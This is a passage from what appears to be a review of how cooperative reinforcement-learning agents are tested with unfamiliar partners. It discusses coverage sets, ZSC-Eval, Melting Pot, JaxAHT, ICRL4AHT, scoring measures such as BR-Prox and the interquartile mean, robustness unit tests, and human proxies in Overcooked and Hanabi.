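If the partner plays D with probability d, then A earns 1 − d and B earns d. The best response is A when d is below one half and B when it is above, and the two are equally good at one half. The partner's infinitely many policies therefore fall into three classes according to the best response. A partner who always plays C and one who always plays E never act alike, but A is the best response to both, so testing with both tests the same response twice.

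Equivalent partners can still differ in how much reward an agent can get with them. In the matching game, for example, a steady and an unsteady A-player differ in this way. Lauffer and colleagues also define a stricter, "valued" equivalence that distinguishes such partners.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, ask which responses an agent must be able to give. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without one. In the game above, A and B form a minimum coverage set. An agent is prepared for any test partner if it can carry out every policy in a coverage set and recognise which one its partner needs. One training partner for each member of a minimum coverage set should therefore be enough to teach the agent all the necessary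 responses. Rahman and colleagues use this argument to design training partners with their method LBRDiv, and ZSC-Eval applies similar reasoning to test partners.

Nobody can list a minimum coverage set for a game like Overcooked by checking every possible partner, because there are infinitely many. If a game has finitely many states and actions, the policies that never act at random form a finite coverage set, but it is usually enormous. Six actions and only 20 states give 6²⁰ such policies, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A program would have to check whether each policy is a best response to some partner, and drop it if not. Rahman and colleagues instead fix a number K and search for K partners that need different responses. The resulting set may leave out important responses, and these cannot be identified from its diversity score.

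ZSC-Eval departs further from the theory because it compares event counts rather than the best responses themselves. In Counter Circuit, the ego agent needs to walk in the same direction as its partner, so clockwise and anticlockwise partners require different best responses. These two best responses may still fetch, cook and deliver the same numbers of items. Their event counts would then be identical and the determinant of the pair would be zero, so the selection would avoid including both conventions.

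Strategically equivalent partners may also be worth testing separately. Suppose two cooks need the same help, but one leaves plates on the counters. An agent that has never seen plates there may fail only with the untidy cook. The coverage argument applies to agents that can already carry out the right response in any state, and many trained agents cannot.

Wang and colleagues compared selecting partners by their best responses with selecting them by the partners' own event counts. Their method produced more varied best responses, but this is almost true by definition, since it maximises that variety. The partners' behaviour is better evidence. In Coordination Ring, the partners chosen by their method used the counters more often, and in a new kitchen called Asymmetric Coordination they also delivered soup on both sides.

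### Whether rewards can stand for requirements

Writing a reward takes much less work than writing a whole policy by hand, and is easy for a new game. For the football task, Wang and colleagues only had to choose weights for passes, catches, shots and the goal reward. However, they acknowledge that choosing good events requires a thorough understanding of the task, that it is hard to list every relevant event, and that the resulting partners may not fully represent those in deployment. They suggest that language models could help write the rewards.

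The Overcooked list shows how much this choice matters. Putting things on counters always has a weight of zero, so no partner is rewarded for it, although Gessler and colleagues found that plates left on counters could make a trained agent fail. If the setting for the game reward does not count towards the limit of three, the table allows only 548 reward functions, and every kind of deployment partner has to fit one of them. A preference for dishes also does not determine which way a cook walks round a ring-shaped kitchen, so partners with the same reward may follow different conventions, and the convention that enters the test depends on the training run.

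The designer also has to guess the weights, because knowing that a person dislikes onions does not determine a number such as −20. Real requirements are also unlikely to include a probability distribution over types of partner. The buyer of a care robot may know that some patients are impatient and others refuse help, but not how many of each the robot will meet.

Selecting for diversity makes the frequencies of partner types in the test even less like those in deployment. In the earlier matching game, Agent X, which always plays A, did slightly better than the watchful Agent Y when 95% of partners were A-players, but much worse when only half were. Suppose 95% of the candidates and 95% of the deployment partners are A-players. Testing with one partner of each kind shows that X fails with B-partners, but ranks the two agents in the wrong order for this deployment. A designer who knows the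 deployment frequencies can correct the ranking by using them to weight the average score.

Like HSP, the method cannot generate partners who adapt. Wang and colleagues define policies that depend only on the current state, so a test partner cannot remember that the ego agent has blocked it twice and give way. If people adapt in this way, the test may be too hard for an agent that relies on their flexibility, or too easy for one that copes only with steady partners.

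The test partners may also be fragile, because each has learned with only one other player. An unfamiliar ego agent can lead a partner into a state that did not occur in its training, where it may stop working. The pair's score will then be low even if the ego agent did nothing unreasonable. The check for a completed delivery does not detect this fragility, because each candidate makes the delivery with the player it trained with.

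### The overlap with HSP

ZSC-Eval makes its test partners much as HSP makes its training partners. Both reward partners for game events, sample different weights of limited size for those events, and train each partner alongside a player that receives the game reward. Both then remove partners that add little variety. Wang and colleagues built most of ZSC-Eval on HSP's code.

HSP also has the best results on the benchmark. It ranks first in 13 (48%) of the 27 settings, which combine nine kitchens with three population sizes. MEP ranks first in 8, and no other method ranks first in more than 2. Wang and colleagues had criticised earlier researchers for making training and test partners by the same method, and this result may reflect the same problem.

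ZSC-Eval selects partners whose best responses differ, whereas HSP selects partners whose own event counts differ. ZSC-Eval also restricts the rewards to encourage reasonable behaviour. These differences affect which partners the test includes, but not how those partners acquire their habits. If HSP uses the same events and weights, it could also draw any reward with at most three preferences. ZSC-Eval's test partners would then be a selection from the kind of partner HSP trains with.

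It is less clear how much HSP gains from the overlap. HSP also trains with MEP partners, so its advantage over MEP probably comes from its partners with preferences. Training with them may prepare an agent for real partners, or only for this test. In football, TrajeDi scores slightly higher than HSP, and HSP's rankings with human partners were mixed.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* also reports results with hand-written partners that differed from HSP's training population. HSP's advantage over other methods was larger with these partners than with models of human players. An overlap in how the training and test partners were produced cannot explain the larger advantage, but the hand-written partners had fixed preferences, which is the kind of behaviour HSP prepares for.

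A more direct test would divide the list of events between training and test partners. HSP could train with partners that have preferences about onions and dishes, then be tested with partners that have preferences about deliveries and standing still. If HSP kept its lead, the overlap would be a less likely explanation for it. The test would still depend on the assumption that real partners resemble agents with fixed preferences.

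### Held-out populations in Melting Pot

An older set of tests uses similar rewards, but each situation was built individually. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, combine a game with a "background population" of bots. Developers may train in the game as much as they like, but never with those bots, which are reserved for testing. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 test situations. In most of the games the players' interests partly conflict, but the collection also includes all five standard Overcooked kitchens.

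The designer first decides how a bot should behave, then rewards events that fit that behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, Leibo and colleagues train several simple habits and connect them with hand-written rules. In the game Clean Up, for example, apples grow only while someone keeps a river clean, and one bot cleans only if other players do. Bots of this kind react to the agents under test, whereas ZSC-Eval's partners react to them only through the current state of the game.

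To guard against fragile bots, Leibo and colleagues also trained their bots alongside others that were likely to resemble the agents under test. They then had each candidate play 10 to 30 games with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected any that did not show the intended behaviour. ZSC-Eval has no comparable check with unfamiliar players.

Agapiou and colleagues describe the same three situations in three of the standard kitchens, where the partner is a skilled cook, an earlier and less skilled version of that cook, or a bot that never moves. In Cramped Room, the motionless bot also blocks access to some of the supplies, so the ego agent has to use others. A low score in one of these situations is easy to interpret, but three partners cover few of the ways cooks can differ. There is also no measure like BR-Div to show which responses are missing.

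Melting Pot's cooking games revealed little about how well the first agents tested in them coordinated with unfamiliar partners, because those agents had not learned to cook. The 2021 collection had two such games, with its own kitchens, and none of the agents did better than chance in them even with the partners they had trained with. Agapiou and colleagues also report very low cooking scores in the later collection. They attribute these scores to their decision not to reward intermediate steps such as filling the pot, which most Overcooked researchers do reward.

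### A mixed suite

The test partners in *JaxAHT*, the library released in September 2026, are hand-written, produced by four training methods, or derived from records of human play. The hand-written foraging partners follow 12 strategies, such as going to the nearest food or waiting for the other player. The hand-written Overcooked partners specialise in jobs such as carrying onions or plates. The eight hand-written Hanabi partners include one that avoids any play that might lose a life and another that takes desperate risks when the deck runs out.

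The human-derived cooks imitate the play in games that Carroll and colleagues recorded. For foraging, the library's developers collected 1,299 new games from 180 people and trained a partner to play well while staying close to human behaviour. For Hanabi, they refer users to another project's models of human players.

Mixing the sources makes the test partners less likely to all share the same blind spot. However, the suite is not based on a particular deployment, and the average weights every partner equally. A source that supplies more partners therefore has more influence on the result, whether or not such partners are common in deployment.

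To check that the Overcooked partners differ, the developers paired each with its best response and trained a neural network to recognise the pair from a record of its play. In Coordination Ring, the network's internal representations of the pairs were largely separate, which shows that the pairs play in recognisably different ways. The partners may still need the same help, because a network could learn to distinguish two cooks by their routes alone.

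The developers chose each method's settings using a separate set of partners, all from the same four training methods that produced some of the test partners. The settings may therefore work better with partners of this kind than with the hand-written and human-derived ones. Scoring each source of partners separately would show whether this matters.

### ZSC-Eval partners under partial observability

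*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses ZSC-Eval's construction in kitchens where players see only their immediate surroundings. For Burrito, one of its games, the designers chose nine preferences in three groups of three, one of which covers plating food, washing plates and delivering dishes. Each partner has a bonus or a penalty for every job in one group and no special preference about the other two. This gives 2³ = 8 partners per group and 24 in all, from which the study selects 12 for each kitchen.

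Enumerating the combinations makes the test easy to describe but leaves gaps. For example, no partner dislikes both washing plates and chopping ingredients, because these jobs belong to different groups. Selection also matters less than in ZSC-Eval, because it keeps half of the candidates whatever the measure. For Overcooked, the study draws 60 candidates from an extended version of Wang and colleagues' list of events and again keeps 12.

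None of the compared methods trains with partners made in this way, so the overlap with HSP does not arise. The study's own method, PIP, estimates where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. It had the highest average score in all four Burrito kitchens. In the Open kitchen it scored 249, while the next best method scored 166, but in Forced Coordination its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error.

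How often the partner is out of sight mattered most for this method, but it was not on the list of preferences. The study therefore measured it after selecting the partners and used it to divide them into four groups. Switching off the agent's estimates of its partner's position and behaviour lowered the score most with the partners that were hidden most often. If a requirement is hard to write as a reward, an experimenter can still use it to sort the partners afterwards, provided the set happens to contain enough partners of each kind.

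## Scoring an agent across unequal partners

A test with twenty partners gives twenty average returns, and most researchers report the mean of these. The mean can mislead because partners differ in how much any agent can achieve with them. A low return may come from a poor ego agent or from a partner that hardly cooks.

An agent might be tested with two partners, one skilled and one slow. The best response to the skilled partner earns 200 points, the value of ten soups, and the best response to the slow one earns 40.

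| | Best response | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the skilled partner | 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Return with the slow partner | 40 | 8 | 36 |
| Mean return | 120 | 94 | 88 |
| Mean share of the best response's return | 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Agent A has the higher mean return, although it achieves only a fifth of what is possible with the slow partner, while agent B achieves at least 70% of what is possible with each partner. A's mean is higher because more points are available with the skilled partner. An agent's return is the best response's return multiplied by the share of it that the agent achieves, so the mean return weights each share in proportion to the best response's return. Here the skilled partner has five-sixths of the weight (200 out of 240).

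Some tests include unequal partners by design. ZSC-Eval includes less skilled versions of its partners. The best response scores about half as much with these as with the finished versions, so a mean of returns would give them about half the weight.

### BR-Prox

Wang and colleagues object to the mean return on two grounds. A figure such as 94 gives no standard for judging how well an agent's skill has carried over to new partners, and it takes no account of the partners' unequal ability to cooperate. Their alternative, best-response proximity or BR-Prox, divides each return by what a best response would earn with the same partner:

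BR-Prox(π) = Aggr over partners π′ of [ J(π, π′) / J(BR_est(π′), π′) ].

BR_est(π′) is an estimate of the best response to π′, usually an agent that has trained with that partner. Aggr is the rule that combines the ratios, such as the mean or the median. A ratio of 1 means the ego agent does as well as the estimated best response. Games with more than two players have one ratio for each combination of partners. In the football task, for example, the six test partners give 168 combinations.

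Dividing by the best response's return does not always change the ranking. In football, where Wang and colleagues also report goals per game, TrajeDi and HSP each scored 0.40, FCP and MEP 0.38, COLE 0.36, E3T 0.31 and self-play 0.09. BR-Prox ranks the seven methods in the same order, apart from ties.

When the two measures disagree, the choice between them depends on what the deployer wants. With one partner of each kind, A's teams earn 188 points in total and B's earn 176, so a restaurant owner who cares only about the number of soups should prefer A. The ratio suits a deployer who wants every partner to get good help, including those with whom only a low score is possible.

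Ratios are also noisier for weak partners. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 20 points across games. ZSC-Eval uses 50 games per partner, so the standard error of the average return would be about 2.8 points. That is 0.014 of the best response's return with the skilled partner and 0.07 with the slow one.

A ratio also makes sense only if zero points means the team achieved nothing. In OvercookedV2, where a wrong dish loses the team 20 points, the ratio can fall far below zero, and the ratio with one bad partner can cancel those with several good ones.

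### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios using the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. With 20 partners, this removes the five lowest and five highest ratios. They chose it for statistical reliability, since a few extreme results cannot dominate the average.

Suppose Agent C achieves 0.90 of the best response's return with 16 of 20 partners and zero return with the other four, while Agent D achieves 0.85 with all 20.

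| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.18 | 0.85 |

C ranks first on the interquartile mean even though it is useless to one partner in five, because that measure discards all four failures. If C were a care robot and its partners were patients, its buyer would most need to know about those four.

Wang and colleagues recognise that one number cannot show how performance varies between partners, and recommend also reporting the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the results. For C, both ends of that range are 0.90, so it does not show the failures either.

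Trimming makes more sense for training runs than for partners. If one run in five goes wrong, the developer can deploy another, but a deployed agent cannot discard a quarter of its partners. An experimenter could therefore trim the runs separately for each partner and include every partner in the final score. HSP's first places in the ZSC-Eval benchmark are based on the interquartile mean, so they are weak evidence of which method does best with the most difficult partners.

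*JaxAHT* uses the same ratio but takes the plain mean over partners, so every failure counts. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the results separately for each partner, so the intervals show how much the score might change with new training runs but not with a different set of partners.

### A small gap between two low scores

The SP-XP gap compares an agent's score with strangers to its self-play score rather than to a best response. The gap can be small because the agent coordinates well with strangers or because it does badly with everyone. Gessler and colleagues' results for two OvercookedV2 kitchens show the difference between these two cases. Their published gaps are up to 14 points away from those calculated by subtracting the average score with strangers from the average self-play score.

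| Kitchen | Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Time Simple | Ordinary self-play | 145 | −81 | 220 |
| Test Time Simple | Added states | 161 | −55 | 230 |
| Test Time Simple | Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 131 |
| Test Time Simple | Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 6 | 25 |
| Demo Cook Simple | Ordinary self-play | 172 | 36 | 138 |
| Demo Cook Simple | Added states | 170 | 112 | 54 |
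| Demo Cook Simple | Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 96 |
| Demo Cook Simple | Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | 25 |

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) has the smallest gap in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens. But in Test Time Simple, its cross-play score is 6, less than a third of the value of one dish. In Demo Cook Simple, it has the lowest cross-play score of the four methods, while agents trained with added states score 112 with unfamiliar partners but have a gap twice as large as FCP's.

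An FCP agent trains with a frozen population and never with a copy of itself, so for FCP the gap does not compare familiar partners with unfamiliar ones. Gessler and colleagues suggest that playing with a copy may be out of distribution for the agent, and add that their FCP population was fairly small. To measure how much the agent's score drops with unfamiliar partners, one would have to compare its cross-play score with its score with the population it trained with.

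When self-play scores are high, the gap shows that a capable agent loses points with unfamiliar partners. It is a poor way to rank methods whose self-play scores are as far apart as 145 and 35.

### When agents beat the best response

By definition, no agent can earn more with a partner than the best response does, so a ratio above 1 means the denominator is too low. In *JaxAHT*, some agents trained to work with many partners did better than the supposed best response to a particular partner.

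To get the estimates, the developers first trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning with each test partner alone. They then paired every agent with every test partner and took the highest return achieved with each partner. For some of the hand-written foraging partners, they could program an ideal teammate and so knew the best return exactly. For the rest, the estimate is only the best result found so far.

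*JaxAHT* attributes the low estimates to what the other agents had learned with other partners. An agent trained with a varied population may already have the skills a difficult partner requires, whereas an agent that starts from scratch with that partner may never learn to earn a reward. Training length may also have contributed. Each best-response agent trained for 10 million steps, while the benchmark's ego agents trained for 30 or 60 million, depending on the task, not counting the steps spent creating their partners.

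As a correction, the developers raised the denominator for each partner to the highest return that any agent had achieved with it. Suppose that the original estimate for a partner is 100 and an agent earns 120. Its ratio falls from 1.2 to 1, and the ratio of every other agent with that partner falls by the same factor. The order of the agents with that partner stays the same, but their overall order can change, as in this example with two partners:

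| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Return with partner 1 | 120 | 90 |
| Return with partner 2 | 60 | 88 |
| Mean ratio with denominators of 100 and 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mean ratio with denominators of 120 and 100 | 0.80 | 0.815 |

E leads before the correction because its return with partner 1 counts for more than 1. Afterwards F leads, although neither agent has changed.

The correction has drawbacks. A ratio of 1 now means "as good as the best agent anyone has tried", so any stronger agent found later will lower every earlier ratio, and ratios from studies that use different denominators cannot be compared. The highest of many measured averages also tends to be inflated by luck, which can make the denominator too high. Scoring the winning pair again in new games would remove most of this error.

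Using the game's maximum score, as adaptation regret does in Hanabi, avoids the estimate but penalises the agent for its partner's limits. This method can't be used in Overcooked, where the maximum score isn't known.

Underestimating the best response also affects training. ROTATE searches for partners with whom the ego agent falls far short of the best response, so if it underestimates the best response to a difficult partner, it may miss a weakness that the agent could have corrected. *JaxAHT* recommends examining how sensitive such methods are to this error, and suggests starting the search for a best response from an agent that already cooperates well with many partners.

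### Partners who need no help

An agent can also earn a high return because its partner does all the work. The clearest example comes from ICRL4AHT, a 2026 benchmark in which Jing and colleagues tested agents meant to adapt by reading a record of their own play. They compared two training methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a model on records of another agent's progress from beginner to expert, so that the model might keep improving in the same way with a new partner. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict what an expert would do, given a record of play with the partner.

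Both trained with 80 learned partners and were tested with partners from four hand-written families, ordered by how much they can do on their own. H1 partners focus on finding out the recipe and do little else. H2 partners keep to their own part of the kitchen, and H3 partners specialise in jobs such as fetching ingredients or delivering dishes. H4 partners choose whichever task seems most useful at the moment and can often run the kitchen alone.

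The table shows average returns in the six kitchens used in training. The last three columns are averages of the published results over H1, H2 and H3.

| Kitchen | H4: Distillation | H4: DPT | H4: random agent | H1–H3: Distillation | H1–H3: DPT | H1–H3: random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | −1.5 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
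| Test Time Simple | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Test Time Wide | −6.3 | −9.3 | 0.0 | −8.4 | −18.1 | 0.0 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 10.8 | 11.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

In four of the six kitchens, an agent that acts at random scores between 35 and 40 points with an H4 partner. The trained agents score exactly 40, so they contribute little to the result. In Test Time Simple, both trained agents average 12.5 over all four families and the random agent averages 12.4. About 10 of those points come from H4, so the average measures how much the partners can do without help.

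The same thing happens to the overall result. Across all six kitchens and four families, Algorithm Distillation averages 8.1, DPT 7.4 and the random agent 7.4. (The averages in the running text of the ICRL4AHT paper differ from these and do not match its tables.) This near-tie hides considerable differences in two kitchens. In Demo Cook Wide, the trained agents outscore the random agent with most families. In Test Time Wide, the random agent's teams score nothing, while the trained agents' teams lose points by delivering wrong dishes, as many as 23 per game for DPT with H1 partners.

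A self-sufficient partner can still show whether an agent gets in the way. In a cramped kitchen that was new to the trained agents, a random agent earned 17.9 points with H4 partners, while Algorithm Distillation earned 3.3 and DPT earned 2.3.

BR-Prox would not necessarily correct for idle agents. If the best possible return with an H4 partner is about 40, a random agent has a ratio of at least 0.88 in those four kitchens. A better measure of the agent's contribution subtracts what a random agent earns with the same partner:

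contribution = ( J(π, π′) − J(random, π′) ) / ( J(BR_est(π′), π′) − J(random, π′) ).

This is 0 for an agent that does no better than a random agent and 1 for a best response. Suppose that the skilled partner in the earlier example earns 120 points with a random agent and the slow partner earns none. With the skilled partner, A's contribution is then 60/80, or 0.75, and B's is 20/80, or 0.25. Averaged over both partners, B still leads, but by 0.575 to 0.475 instead of 0.80 to 0.55. If the best response hardly improves on a random agent, the denominator is close to zero and the partner cannot be used to measure cooperation.

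The H4 partners also make it harder to tell whether the agents learn during play. Each agent played 100 games with each partner, and an agent that works out how its partner behaves should score more in the later games. Jing and colleagues subtracted the average return in the first 20 games from the average in the last 20 and found little change for any method. An agent that scores a constant 40 with an H4 partner may have had nothing left to gain. A constant score of zero with an H1 partner looks like a failure to adapt, but checking whether a better score was possible requires the best response's return.

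Other results make a failure to adapt the more likely explanation. In Demo Cook Wide, where scores were well below 40 even with H4 partners, returns did not rise either. In Test Time Wide, giving Algorithm Distillation a record four times as long changed its average only from −7.9 to −8.8. DPT improved from −15.9 to −8.7, but still did worse than an agent acting at random. Showing the agents every action their partner took instead raised Algorithm Distillation's average there to −3.6 and DPT's to −11.8. Larger models and a different type of network did not produce clear learning during play.

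### Testing for particular failures

Even a good average over well-chosen partners can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent stops working in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 games. The situation has a 37% chance of never arising in a test of 20 partners with 50 games each. If it arises once, it lowers the mean return by about 0.1%. If 100,000 people then each play one game a day with the agent, it fails about 100 of them daily.

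Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrow a solution from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right answer in a case they think might cause trouble. Knott and colleagues do the same for Overcooked agents by placing the agent in a chosen situation and checking whether it does the sensible thing within a time limit. Their tests are of three types:

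- State tests use an unusual kitchen. For example, someone has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- Partner tests use a partner whose behaviour calls for a particular response. For example, a stubborn partner wants to deliver a soup and the agent is in the way, so it should move.
- Partner tests with memory require the agent to notice a pattern. For example, the partner has stood still for some time, and the agent should take over its work.

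To write the tests, they list situations that might cause trouble and turn each into one or two concrete cases, keeping only those where the right behaviour is obvious to a person. They then vary details such as the cooks' positions, because a trained agent may pass in one position and fail in another. Finally, they watch and play with real agents to find further weaknesses.

None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, they also tried a hand-designed planning agent, which passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the tests with memory. The planning agent has almost no memory, so many of the tests with memory evidently do not require it, and passing them is weak evidence that an agent has recognised what kind of partner it has.

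When Knott and colleagues trained agents from a wider variety of starting states, the agents passed more of the tests but earned a lower average reward with held-out partners. Someone who looked only at the reward would have missed the gain on the tests and rejected the change.

Searching automatically for an agent's failures would save the work of writing tests, but it is hard to set up in a cooperative game. A partner that is free to do anything can block the serving counter and reduce every agent's score to zero. Hand-written tests avoid this problem, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of. Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust. A pass rate is also an average, so failing a test with a misplaced onion counts as much as failing one with a partner who has stopped responding, unless the tester weights them differently.

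The results for each test or partner are therefore worth publishing along with the total. With 20 or 30 partners, they fit in one table, which could list the returns of the agent, the estimated best response and a random agent with each partner. The breakdown by family in ICRL4AHT shows that H4 partners supply most of the points. Without it, a reader would see only that the trained agents and the random one nearly tie.

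### Choosing the weights

Every overall score weights the partners, even if nobody chose the weights. A mean of returns gives more weight to partners with whom higher returns are possible, while a mean of ratios weights every partner in the pool equally. The interquartile mean gives no weight to the partners with whom the agent does worst. None of these weights is based on a deployment.

If a deployer knows how common each kind of partner is, those frequencies are the obvious weights. Let w be the fraction of deployment partners who are like the skilled one in the first example, and let the rest be like the slow one. Agent A's expected return is 8 + 172w and B's is 36 + 104w, so A earns more if w is above 41%. On the ratio measure, A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and B scores 0.9 − 0.2w, so A is ahead only if w is above 78%. Between 41% and 78%, the choice depends on whether the deployer values points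 or the proportion of the possible return that the agent achieves with each partner. Outside that range the two measures agree, and a rough guess at w is enough.

Often nobody knows the frequencies in advance. Villin and colleagues therefore train against an adversarial prior, the mixture of partners that is worst for the agent. One can compare finished agents in the same spirit, by their results with the least favourable partner, but the answer still depends on the measure:

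| Worst result | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 8 | 36 | B |
| Lowest ratio | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |
| Most points lost compared with the best response | 32 | 60 | A |

The lowest return is the least useful of these for judging an agent, because it usually comes from the least capable partner, and even a best response to that partner earns little.

The weights should also reflect how much harm a failure does and who suffers it. A warehouse operator can add up the output of all its teams, so a gain with one partner can make up for a loss with another, but the buyer of a care robot cannot offset a patient who gets no help against one who gets slightly better help. That buyer could set a minimum ratio for every kind of patient, say 0.5, and then compare the expected results of only the robots that meet it. Agent A, with a ratio of 0.2 for slow partners, would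 be excluded however rare those partners were.

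## Testing with people and with models of people

Many agents' deployment partners will be people. Tests with people are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly, so researchers often test with human proxies, which are models that imitate recorded human play.

### Imitating human cooks

Carroll and colleagues made the first proxies for Overcooked from games between pairs of people recruited online. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored below roughly what one person could have scored alone. This left between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

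Their method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. The model receives a description of the current state s, including the positions of the other cook and the nearest onion, and gives a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy π that minimises

− Σ log π(a | s),

with the sum running over all recorded moves. The total is small when the model gives high probabilities to the actions people actually took. The resulting models sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other again and again, so a simple rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

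To keep training and testing apart, Carroll and colleagues split each kitchen's games into two sets and trained a model of human play on each. One model was the training partner for a "human-aware" agent, which learned by reinforcement learning, and the other was the test proxy. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the proxy they struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the score of an agent that had trained with it.

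Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying a soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even with a person in the way. People learned to step aside, which the proxy could not do. The test with the proxy also favoured the human-aware agent, because its training partner and the proxy were built with the same method from the same collection of games. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two models were probably more like each other than like a real person.

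### Scores and preferences

Strouse and colleagues tested FCP with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. People delivered the most soups with FCP agents, and more with human-aware agents than with self-play agents. Leaving the old checkpoints out of FCP's training population lowered the score. Tests with the human proxy had already produced the same three results, although the team had recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the proxy on half of that data. Tests with even a crude proxy can therefore reveal some large differences between methods.

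After every two games, the participants said which partner they preferred. They preferred FCP to every alternative. They also preferred the human-aware agents to agents from population play, although the number of soups delivered did not differ significantly between the two. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around people, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

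Scores and preferences diverged more sharply in Hanabi. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared a hand-written agent with a learning agent that had trained to play with strangers. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with. The researchers found no significant difference in the teams' scores, but participants generally viewed the learning agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

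A follow-up with 241 participants, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), looked for measurements that would predict such preferences without a human study. Its agents included a hand-written one and three levels of Off-Belief Learning. Several measures taken from games between agents, including how well an agent teamed up with other agents, predicted a person's preference better than the score the person and the agent achieved together. Cross-play may therefore help predict whether people will like an agent, as well as how many points they will score with it.

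Scores and preferences sometimes agree. In the ZSC-Eval study, described below, participants' rankings of the agents generally matched the scores. Deployers still have reason to measure both, because people can often stop using an agent they dislike.

### What imitation leaves out

Wang and colleagues criticise human proxies as too uniform to represent the variety of real people and hard to extend to a new game.

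Like ZSC-Eval's partners, a proxy may also stop working in unfamiliar situations, including some that a person would handle easily.

Another weakness comes from combining many people into one model. Suppose that in ten rounds of the matching game, half of all people always play A and half always play B. A proxy without memory that imitates all of them will choose at random in every round, so every agent scores 5 on average with it. With the real people, an agent that always plays A also averages 5, but one that copies its partner from the second round on averages 9½. The proxy reproduces the overall frequency of each choice, but testing with it cannot reveal the better agent because no real person behaves like the proxy.

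A proxy with a memory could avoid this by using its first choice to determine which kind of person to imitate for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues' proxies took only the current state as input. The lack of memory matters less where the state shows what a person is doing, for example through the direction a cook is facing.

### Hanabi proxies that developers cannot copy

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger proxies from far more data. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from an online site. All the players followed the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players on the site learn and combine.

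The proxies began as imitation models with a memory of the game so far. In self-play, the two-player models lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. The training minimises

(1 − λ) L + λ D(π_BC ‖ π_HP),

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's action probabilities π_HP have moved from those of the imitation model, π_BC. With λ at 0, only the game score counts, and with λ at 1, only imitation does.

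After this training, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and scored zero in at most one game in a thousand. They became slightly worse at predicting human moves. Each proxy's top-ranked move matched the human player's 63% of the time, down from about 66% and 71% for the models they started from. In many positions several moves are reasonable, and the human move was among the proxy's top four 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints roughly as often as people did.

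Dizdarević and colleagues have not released the proxies or most of the games. Developers may train on the 3,079 games they have released, 1,858 of them with two players. To test an agent, a developer first registers the experiment and then receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. The results go on a public leaderboard. These rules make it hard to tune an agent to the test partners or to report only the best of many attempts.

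The table shows some of the first two-player results. The last column measures the error in predicting human moves, with lower figures being better.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
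| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Imitation model alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

The imitation model in this table learned only from the released games. It predicts human moves better than any other entrant but has the lowest score, so predicting what people do is not enough to play well with them. The best response to that model cooperates well but predicts people badly. Off-Belief Learning has the highest score and uses no human data. It also scored higher than Other-Play when each was paired with Clone Bot, an earlier imitation of human players.

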